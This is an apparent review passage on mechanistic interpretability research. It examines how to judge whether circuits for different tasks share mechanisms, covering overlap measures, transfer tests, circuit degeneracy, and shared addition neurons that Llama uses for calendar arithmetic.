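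The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could perform calculation reasonably well, though it shared few edges with the calculation circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few shared edges may matter a lot, so low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are independent. Circuit size may also contribute to the transfer, because keeping a fixed 2.5% of edges can add unnecessary ones to the circuit for an easy task. Transfer from the spelling circuits was weaker when the researchers kept only as many edges as each task needed.

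How important the shared components are to each task can also matter, and a Jaccard index ignores this because it gives every head equal weight. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) found that grammar and arithmetic shared many weakly contributing heads in Gemma-9B, while arithmetic and word problems shared more of the consistently important ones. Each task's most important heads were largely its own. They judged heads by whether a simple classifier could still separate right from wrong examples, not by the model's own answers.

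### Do tasks group by the kind of thinking they need?

The largest comparison so far covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores.

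Tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test this difference, the researchers shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times and recalculated it each time. The real difference was far larger than expected by chance (p < 0.0001).

This test checks whether overlap depends on the tasks' domains, which is more useful than checking whether it exceeds zero. Two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would have an index of only 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains overlapped about 60 times as much as expected from uniform random selection. A hypergeometric test would have found highly significant overlap for almost every pair of tasks.

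Ablation showed how little the overlap between domains mattered. Han and colleagues replaced the selected neurons' activity with activity from a version of the prompt that has a different answer:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
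| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

These results show that the neuron-level specificity Li and Subramani found also occurs in much larger models, and that related tasks can share important neurons. It is less certain that they do so because they need the same kind of reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt template, and eight of the nine arithmetic tasks were variations on the same kinds of sum. Shuffling the labels breaks up these groups too, so the test can't distinguish a shared domain from a shared format.

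Han and colleagues partly answer this objection. The two prompts in each pair use the same template, which should cancel out neurons that respond only to the template, though not those that help produce a particular type of answer. The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. There, the analysis separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If differences in prompt wording were enough to separate them, it might have done so in GPT-2 too. But GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models, so it may be less sensitive to format. A stricter test would compare only tasks from the same domain that have different templates and types of answer.

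## Token copying and proof steps: different circuits for one behaviour

Circuits for different tasks can share many components without sharing a mechanism. It is also a mistake to infer that a model has two mechanisms just because it has two different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how easily this can happen by extracting circuits for a single task from prompts that differed only in how common their words were.

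### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt was a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again. A model that copies the earlier sequence should predict the target next. Induction heads can do this with any words, so the task is the same for rare words as for common ones.

The researchers made four sets of prompts from words in different frequency bands, matched for length, and a fifth that mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They drew three samples of words for each set. For each sample, they extracted a circuit from each of five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits in total. They used ACDC, a method that prunes the whole graph edge by edge.

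The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, only 27% of edges appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest. Circuits for rarer words were larger in every model except the smallest. A researcher who found one circuit per frequency band could easily conclude that the model handles rare words separately.

But repeating the extraction within a band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC keeps, but it explains very little of the variation.

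The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rarer words, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92% on more common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the difference reversed in four of the five models, so rare words don't always need more circuitry.

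Edges found in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core that recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since those edges alone recovered only 14% in the largest model. If the model has several routes for the same signal, each extraction may keep a different one, so keeping only the edges common to all five can exclude every route.

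To check whether a band's circuit contained anything especially useful for that band, the researchers added its remaining edges to the ones common to all five conditions and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on other bands / gain in accuracy on its own band

This ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where the edges added 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. The test may be less specific than this suggests. The researchers describe the added edges as found in a single band, but they also report that such edges contribute almost nothing once the shared core is in place. In every model, the gain matches the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included some shared by two, three or four bands, which we would expect to transfer.

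Circuits also kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, but zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, with little advantage to detect. When they ablated with averages instead, transfer efficiency in the largest model was 66%, although the difference between bands was not significant. There is strong evidence that the bands share most of their mechanism, and weaker evidence that they share all of it.

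### What a circuit test leaves connected

A sufficiency test depends on what counts as inside the circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 100 later components and the extraction method keeps only one of them. An *edge-level* test leaves that edge intact and patches the other 99. A *source-level* test leaves all 100 intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the edge-level and source-level tests on the edges common to all five conditions. The source-level test inflated accuracy by 85 percentage points in the largest model, from about 12% to 97%, and by 22 points in the smallest. These shared edges are only part of each full circuit. The full circuits in the largest model already score 88% at edge level, so a source-level test can inflate their accuracy by at most 12 points.

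Most earlier comparisons, including the one that found 78% overlap between the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits, worked at source level or with whole heads. This is a reasonable way to find which heads take part in a task, but it tests claims about their connections poorly, because two circuits with the same heads but different edges will get the same result.

### A task with two different rules

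The copying result is informative only if the same tests can detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines the rule. One cue means "find the earlier occurrence of this token and copy what came next", and the other means "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table". Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

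Before extracting any circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used different components. In six models, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. They then ran the usual analysis on those six models.

| Conditions compared | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
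|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, smallest Pythia model | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Word frequency, largest Pythia model | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Copying rule and memorised table | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a clean separation, but the researchers had selected these small models because the rules separated cleanly in them. Two mechanisms in a pretrained language model might share more components and be harder to tell apart.

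### By-products of the search

Biologists use the word *degeneracy* for structurally different parts that can perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuits are degenerate in this sense and that ACDC samples from a large set of equivalent ones. The order in which ACDC deletes edges helps explain why it can find different circuits. If two edges carry the same signal, deleting either has little effect, but the remaining edge then becomes essential. A tiny difference between prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps.

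They say their results directly support the claims that repeated extractions give different circuits and that different circuits can do the same job. The results are also consistent with the model having several independent pathways, but testing that would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

They also compare the band-specific edges to spandrels, as Solé and Valverde did with network motifs. An independent importance score supports the comparison, since it ranked 59% to 84% of these edges too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. However, a feed-forward loop that arises from gene duplication is a by-product within the cell's network itself. The band-specific edges are also part of the model, but their status as "rare-word edges" is a by-product of the search.

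### How many circuits are there?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked every possible circuit in a network small enough to allow it, with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

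XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so many wrong explanations can pass the test. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This suggests that a model trained on many tasks has fewer redundant circuits, but Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over to language models.

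The number of adequate circuits also depends on how much error a researcher will accept. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looked for small sets of neurons sufficient for a task in a network wired like a real nervous system. Only one of the minimal circuits it found was good enough at a tolerance of 0.05, but at least three were at 0.10, each with 148 or 149 neurons.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits by penalising the reuse of edges from an earlier one. They found two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each always ranked the right name above the wrong one, even with every other edge set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

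The researchers describe this as close to chance. The graph has about 32,500 edges, so two random circuits of these sizes would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

The real circuits shared twice as many edges, even though the search had penalised every shared edge. A low Jaccard index can make this extra overlap easy to miss when both circuits are small.

The same problem affects their larger experiment, in which they extracted 20 circuits for the task. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 11 appeared in all 20. That is 0.15%, which understates how much the circuits have in common, because if each were a random 3% of the graph, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20. When the researchers ran the model on those 11 edges alone, it chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

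### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which still chose the right name 86.7% of the time:

input → first MLP block → head 7 of layer 10 → output

Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative mover, which probably explains how such a small circuit can work. The edge into the head supplies only the content it copies, not where to attend, so the head must attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, without the steps that steer the mover heads in the full model.

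Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, though removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits they had already found cut those circuits' average accuracy to 52%, about chance. A new search that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without the three edges only when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

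That is weak evidence for a second way to do the original task. If the prompt always begins "When Mary and John" and John is always the giver, the right answer is always the first name, or always the second if the order is reversed. A circuit can succeed on either version by picking the name in the right position, without detecting that a name is repeated.

Much of the variety among circuits also comes from search objectives that require them to reproduce little of the model's behaviour. When another method searched for indirect-object circuits that matched the full model's predictions for every word in the vocabulary, any two of them had a Jaccard index of at least 0.34. The lowest index fell to 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the answer right.

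Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a task must have different circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, the effect of a subset of edges is the sum of their contributions. Thirty edges have more than a billion subsets (2³⁰), so some of these sums will nearly coincide. If the model favours the right answer by a clear margin, those subsets give the same answer. The proof ignores normalisation and treats the network as locally linear, so it gives a reason to expect many circuits but doesn't show how many a real model has.

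### Breaking ties between heads

Choices made after extraction can also create or remove overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, given proofs of p and of q, the model has to produce the command that proves "p and q". They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had fixed 75% of the weights at zero. Each had 1,024 attention heads.

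They ranked the heads in each circuit by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them, then compared the top ten from each. The average Jaccard index was 0.67, equivalent to eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by numerical order. If every head in both models were tied, for example, the top tens would be identical. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, equivalent to about half a shared head out of ten.

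A significance test would not have caught this. The original overlap had p < 0.001 when compared with random sets drawn from the heads that had reached any top ten, but that null model didn't include the tie-breaking rule, so overlap caused by the rule counted as evidence of shared structure. The top tens of models trained from different random seeds also had overlap indices of up to 0.95, which was another warning sign because separately trained models have little reason to put the same function in heads with the same number.

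For the same reason, an index of 0.03 doesn't show that the two proof models work differently. In an example that Sheng and Fu present as representative, attention in both models selected information and wrote it to the residual stream, and later MLP components raised the logits of the right command, though the two models used different components for these steps.

They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer, component type and role, in the single-rule and multi-rule circuits. The overlap index was 0.163, which is significantly above the 0.126 expected if every group was equally likely to be chosen (p = 0.04), but not significantly above the 0.155 expected if groups with higher scores were more likely (p = 0.32). With 50% of the weights at zero instead of 75%, the overlap was 0.326, well above the 0.186 expected under the second, stricter null model, so the near-chance result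 doesn't hold for every pair of models.

### Extra components for longer proofs

Some of the proofs require more than one rule. To prove "(p and q) or r" from p and q, the model has to choose the left side of the "or" and then combine p with q. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits for five such tasks and for the single rules involved, this time using individual MLP neurons and attention-output channels as components. They called a component a *bridge* if it was in the multi-rule circuit but not in either single-rule circuit.

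Bridges made up 16% and 34% of the multi-rule circuits in the two groups of models that improved most on these proofs during reinforcement learning, and at most 5% in the others. This is only a loose association, since the group with fewer bridges improved more (31 percentage points, against 25). Ablation is a better test. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, removing all the bridges had these effects on the share of commands predicted correctly:

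| Goal to prove | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 100% | 93% |
| (p or q) and r | 99.5% | 94% |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 99% | 46% |
| (p and q) and r | 99.5% | 40.5% |
| (p or q) or r | 97.5% | 29.5% |

Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher, whereas removing a matched set of non-bridge components badly reduced accuracy on both kinds of task. The bridges are therefore nearly specific to an operation, because the model needs them to combine rules but not to apply a rule once.

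The pattern was much less clear in three other models. In nine of the 15 combinations of model and task, removing the bridges reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. In one case, removing all of the bridges' components, about 54,000 in total, changed nothing. The circuit an extraction method finds can evidently include components that the task doesn't need. The bridges also aren't evidence of a general ability to combine rules. Similar models that scored 96% on the usual format scored 3% or less when the researchers changed the distractors, the labels or the order of the prompt.

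### When does a difference count?

Low overlap between two circuits is evidence that their mechanisms differ only if it would be less likely with a shared mechanism. Suppose the Jaccard index is below 0.4 for 95% of circuit pairs with different mechanisms and 80% of pairs with the same mechanism. An index below 0.4 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2, which should raise a researcher's confidence that the mechanisms differ from 50% to only 54%. Repeated extractions under the same conditions show how much overlap to expect from a single mechanism. Against that baseline, an index of 0.37 is unremarkable for the largest Pythia model, but 0.21 is strikingly low for the two-rule models.

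High overlap needs the same caution, because a tie-breaking rule or a biased extraction method can produce it without any shared mechanism. If the search is sampling from many adequate circuits, neither high nor low overlap means much until researchers compare what the circuits do. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a good start, but Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that their method keeps or deletes an edge at every prompt position at once, so two circuits may appear interchangeable even if they use the same edge at different positions.

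Transfer tests also need prompts on which the possible algorithms give different answers. The three-edge circuit and a full indirect-object circuit both usually choose "Mary" when only "John" is repeated. If the three-edge circuit counts names, it should have no consistent preference when both names appear twice. On those prompts, GPT-2 small still favours the correct name 77% of the time.

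## Months, weekdays and hours: one addition mechanism in Llama

We can test whether two tasks use the same operation by inserting an intermediate result from one into the other. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* with Llama-3.1-8B, on questions like "What month is six months after August?"

The evidence suggests that Llama finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It seems to use the same addition step for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock. There was reason to expect it to rotate halfway round a 12-month circle instead, because language models represent the months in a circle and small networks trained on modular addition calculate with circles.

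Llama got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% right when the sum was larger and the answer had to wrap around. This suggests that it doesn't add months by moving around a circle, where going from December to January would be a step like any other.

### Swapping one part of an activation

Ordinary patching replaces a component's whole activation, which may contain the starting month, the offset and much else. To swap only one of these, Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It looks for a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the activity, that contains the chosen piece of information. The swap then changes the activation only along those directions:

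new activation = original + part of (donor − original) that lies in the subspace

Suppose that the original prompt asks for two months after April and the donor prompt asks for six months after October. The expected answer depends on what the subspace is supposed to contain:

- swapping the starting month gives two months after October, which is December;
- swapping the offset gives six months after April, which is October;
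- swapping the answer gives April, the donor's own answer.

Training adjusts the directions until swaps produce the expected answers, while the model stays fixed. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each task and each piece of information, then tested it on 512 new pairs of prompts. The subspaces they later used had 8 to 16 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream.

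Swapping the starting point or the offset at the last token, just before the MLP block in layer 18, worked on 93% to 99% of test pairs in the three calendar tasks. Just after that block, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked 85% to 98% of the time. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Plain addition followed a similar pattern, although its two inputs were harder to separate, with success rates of only 62% and 64%.

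### From 14 to February and back

Similar results in the same layer could come from four separate mechanisms, so Feucht and colleagues swapped activity between tasks. They inserted the activity for "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, using the combined answer subspaces of both tasks. If the model computes a sum before answering month questions, it should now answer "February".

At layer 18, these swaps produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time in every calendar task. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy on sums of that size. The model also answered with a month rather than the number 14, so the later layers were still converting the sum.

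In the other direction, inserting the activity for "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month.

This second experiment is the better evidence against rotation. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, so rotating around a 12-month circle would end at the same point. But the sums are 3 and 15, and the model gave different numbers when the researchers inserted the two activations into addition prompts. Inserting activations this way also recovered the correct sum in 63% of tests on month questions that the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June.

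Swaps like these are more informative than overlap because they test what the shared activity represents. A general-purpose component could appear in the circuits for both addition and months, but its presence in both would not lead us to expect 14 to become February and 15 to become March. Each subspace was trained on pairs from a single task, so training did not fit the subspaces to these cross-task results.

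Feucht and colleagues had to adjust their weekday numbering after seeing the results. They had assumed that Monday was 1, but sums from weekday questions came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. They then used the new numbering to predict the reverse swaps, and it worked reasonably well. Adjusting a single constant can't create a consistent pattern across many days and offsets, but it does make the weekday result less of a prediction than the month result.

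A successful swap also doesn't show that the same neurons calculated both sums, because two separate mechanisms could write their results in a common format that later layers can use. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found that a model's activity had much the same numerical structure whether the model calculated a number or repeated one from the prompt. To show that the tasks share the addition itself, researchers have to find the parts of the model that perform it.

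### A sum on several circles

The common format represents a number by its position on several circles. Its position on a circle with *period* 10, for example, gives the remainder after division by 10. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and moving the activity around these circles often changed the number as intended.

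Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from an interpretability company involved in the Llama research, explains how this turns one addition into several smaller ones. With one more circle added, its example of 6 + 8 becomes:

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
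| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The first three circles can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, but the fourth can. A circle with period 100 would distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart. On the circle with period 2, they are 180° apart, so a small error matters much less.

Feucht and colleagues found these circles by training linear probes on addition prompts. The circles had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes revealed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the calendar tasks, even though those tasks have cycles of 7, 12 and 24. These periods may also explain the extra hundreds. Since 100 is a multiple of all six periods, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

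Finding a pattern doesn't show that a model uses it, as the LSTM's unusable number patterns illustrated, so the researchers used the addition probes to change the sum in calendar questions. Moving the circles from 7 to 6 in "What is four months after March?" should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers followed the new sum, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Steering also worked unevenly and largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because the steering pushed the activity so far outside its natural range.

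The weekday numbering looks odd here too, because steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but this may be the same numbering as before. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10. They steered weekdays using only the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, on which 10 and 0 have the same position.

Llama does represent weekdays in a circle, but the circle seems to have little to do with the addition. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model computes the sum. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activity around the weekday circle in an early layer of the same model. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if the circle were seven separate states. Separate states would suit a mechanism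 that looks up a number for each day, but most of their prompts were ordinary sentences with no arithmetic.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that calculate the sum, Feucht and colleagues scored every neuron in the layer 18 MLP block. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. The score measures how much of that vector lies in a task's answer subspace:

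score = length of the part inside the subspace / length of the whole vector

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the block, scored above 0.4 for addition. The same cut-off gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. A random vector would score about 0.06 (√(16/4,096)) against a 16-dimensional subspace.

The researchers chose 0.4 by eye, so the number 28 has no special significance. The counts may also differ between tasks largely because the subspaces differ in size. Those for months and weekdays have 8 dimensions, while those for hours and addition have 16, and a larger subspace can contain more of a neuron's vector.

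Ablation tests the neurons without relying on the subspaces that selected them. For calendar questions with offsets of up to one full cycle, and for addition of numbers up to 100, accuracy was:

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 left in that block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
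| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The third column of figures tests sufficiency within one block, since the rest of the model stayed intact. The neurons need other components to supply their inputs and convert the result. Most of the extra addition errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Ablating the 28 neurons also reduced accuracy on reworded calendar questions.

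The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's response repeats with its period as the sum increases, and the group writes to the circle with the same period. One of the two period-2 neurons responds to sums of an even and an odd number, and the other to sums of two even numbers. Setting just these two neurons to zero made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

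Llama's neurons can combine two inputs because each one multiplies two signals. In about 17 of the 28, one signal depends mainly on the starting point in calendar questions and the other on the offset. A trigonometric identity shows why multiplication could help:

cos x × cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y)

If x and y are the two numbers' angles on a circle, the product contains a term for their sum and a term for their difference, which other neurons in the group could cancel. But in plain addition, both signals in every neuron depend on both numbers. The neurons therefore produce the same kind of output in all four tasks but receive their inputs slightly differently.

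The change across the block and the neurons' dependence on both inputs are good evidence that the neurons add, but not that they only add. These ablations can't show that either, because all the tasks require a sum. The neurons might also be necessary for repeating a number, or for naming next month when the prompt has already given the answer. Ablating them on such tasks would test this.

### Could training have created the result?

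A learned subspace can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used unrestricted nonlinear maps to perfectly match an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. Feucht and colleagues used low-dimensional linear subspaces, so this extreme case doesn't apply to their work.

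But swaps along linear subspaces can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose signal X is 1 on the donor prompt and −1 on the original, but nothing later in the model uses it. Signal Y is 0 on both prompts, but would change the answer if it were 1. A swap along the diagonal between X and Y moves the original's (X, Y) values from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the answer, even though Y is the same on both prompts when the model runs normally.

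Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the proposed test for illusions would also reject faithful explanations. They add that the suspect subspaces in MLP layers produced the expected answer at most 4.2% of the time, far below the rates in Llama. Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely with swaps in the residual stream, which is where Feucht and colleagues made theirs.

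A later objection concerns the training objective. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with patching the whole activation, which involves no training. For one word in a movie review, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching a single direction learned by DAS produced 86%. A part can have more effect than the whole if the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 places the change in the input could reach. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to objectives that reward a larger effect, including cross-entropy, which Feucht and colleagues used.

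The success rates in Llama therefore don't measure how much the model normally relies on each subspace. But some findings don't depend on training. When Feucht and colleagues patched whole activations between weekday questions, the answer first appeared at the last token around layer 18. Although learned subspaces helped select the 28 neurons, training can't explain why zeroing them cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%.

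The evidence comes from only one model and only from questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions like "What month is four months before July?", and they did not determine how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### Different circuits, same shift

Results from another model seem to be evidence against shared neurons. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied nine cyclic tasks in which the model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through a sequence, such as the months, musical notes or the columns of a chessboard. They found a circuit of MLP neurons in a single layer for each of the seven tasks that passed their checks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

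The median Jaccard index between circuits was only 0.122. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 22% of their neurons. Random circuits would share that many on average only if each contained about 22% of the layer, so even this low overlap could be well above chance if the circuits were sparse.

Desai and Pendharkar then tested whether activity from one task could help with another. While the model answered a weekday question, for example, they set the neurons of the month circuit to zero, then filled them with activity from a month question. They measured

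restoration = margin recovered by the donor activity / margin lost by zeroing

Among donor prompts that started at a similar point in their cycle, restoration was 0.651 higher (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838) when the donor involved the same shift, such as two steps forward, than when it involved a different one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if zeroing reduced the margin from 4 to 2, a matching donor might raise it to 3.5 and a mismatched one to only 2.2.

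This suggests that the activity carries information about the shift, and that several tasks can use this information. But the mismatched donor usually moved two steps backwards, which is the opposite direction for forward questions, so the effect might depend mostly on direction.

The other controls make the result harder to interpret. One used donor activity from the opposite side of the cycle, and another used random neurons in place of the circuit. Matching donors beat the average of all three controls by 0.252. If both averages cover the same comparisons, the average advantage over the other two controls was only

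(3 × 0.252 − 0.651) / 2 ≈ 0.05

The gap between matching and mismatched donors therefore came more from the mismatched donors being unusually bad than from the matching donors being unusually good. The experiment is better evidence that the wrong shift interferes with an answer than that a particular circuit supplies the right one.

All seven circuits met the sufficiency threshold on the prompts used to select them, but only three met it on new prompts. Some of the low overlap may also come from the search, as it may for the copying circuits for common and rare words. Desai and Pendharkar didn't report how much repeating the search on the same task changes the circuits.

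### The neurons or the operation?

The Qwen experiment doesn't show that different neurons perform the same operation. The researchers put donor activity into the same neurons it came from, and counted only cases where zeroing those neurons had affected the other task. Some weekday questions therefore depended on the month circuit's neurons, even though few of those neurons belonged to the weekday circuit. The few shared neurons may have caused the effect, or the search may have missed others that both tasks use.

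These results don't contradict the Llama results either. The prompts for Qwen gave the order of each cycle and included worked examples, and a shift of one or two steps may not require general addition. Desai and Pendharkar also tested Llama, but only ten comparisons were eligible, and they searched for circuits in layer 14 rather than layer 18.

In Llama, the unit is better defined by the operation than by the 28 neurons, which make up most of its implementation in one block. A different cut-off would change the list of neurons but not the prediction that a sum of 14 becomes February. Another model could perform the same operation with other neurons, or with a separate set for each task.

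However, the particular neurons matter to someone editing a model, because changing these 28 neurons to correct Llama's arithmetic could also change its answers about dates. Low overlap between circuits wouldn't rule out such side effects in Qwen, where zeroing one task's neurons could affect another task whose circuit excludes most of them.

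## Sums in digits, words and code: does shared circuitry predict success

If a shared subcircuit is a genuine unit, knowing when a model uses it should help us predict which new problems the model will solve. Arithmetic is a convenient test, because models that add well in digits often fail on the same sums in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems such as 44 + 22. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

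To find the circuit for a format, the researchers paired each problem with a version with opposite signs, such as 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answers to both. They then used attribution patching to score each MLP neuron at the last token by how much it shifted the model's preference from one answer to the other. Because the method doesn't use the correct answers, it works even in formats where the model is usually wrong. The top 1% of neurons by average score formed the circuit.

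| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit (mean Jaccard index) | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 means the English and digit circuits share about 25% of their neurons. Two random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.005, but in Han and colleagues' study, even circuits for tasks from different domains scored well above that baseline.

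The correlations are more interesting, but they come from only 13 models, some from the same family. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the data don't show that Italian differs from English. A common cause could also explain the correlations. For example, more training on Spanish text could improve a model's Spanish arithmetic and separately make its Spanish circuit more like its digit circuit.

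### Predicting single problems

Predictions about individual problems avoid some of these difficulties, because they compare problems within the same model and format. For each problem in words, de Varda and colleagues calculated

loading = sum of the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit

The scores are scaled so that the model's preference is 0 on the prompt with opposite signs and 1 on the original. Suppose "forty-four plus twenty-two" has a loading of 0.4. If we ran the model on "forty-four minus twenty-two" with the circuit's neurons set to their activity from the "plus" prompt, we would expect the preference to move about 40% of the way towards the "plus" answer.

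Problems a model solved had higher loadings on average than problems it got wrong. The relationship was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 means loading accounts for about 14% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

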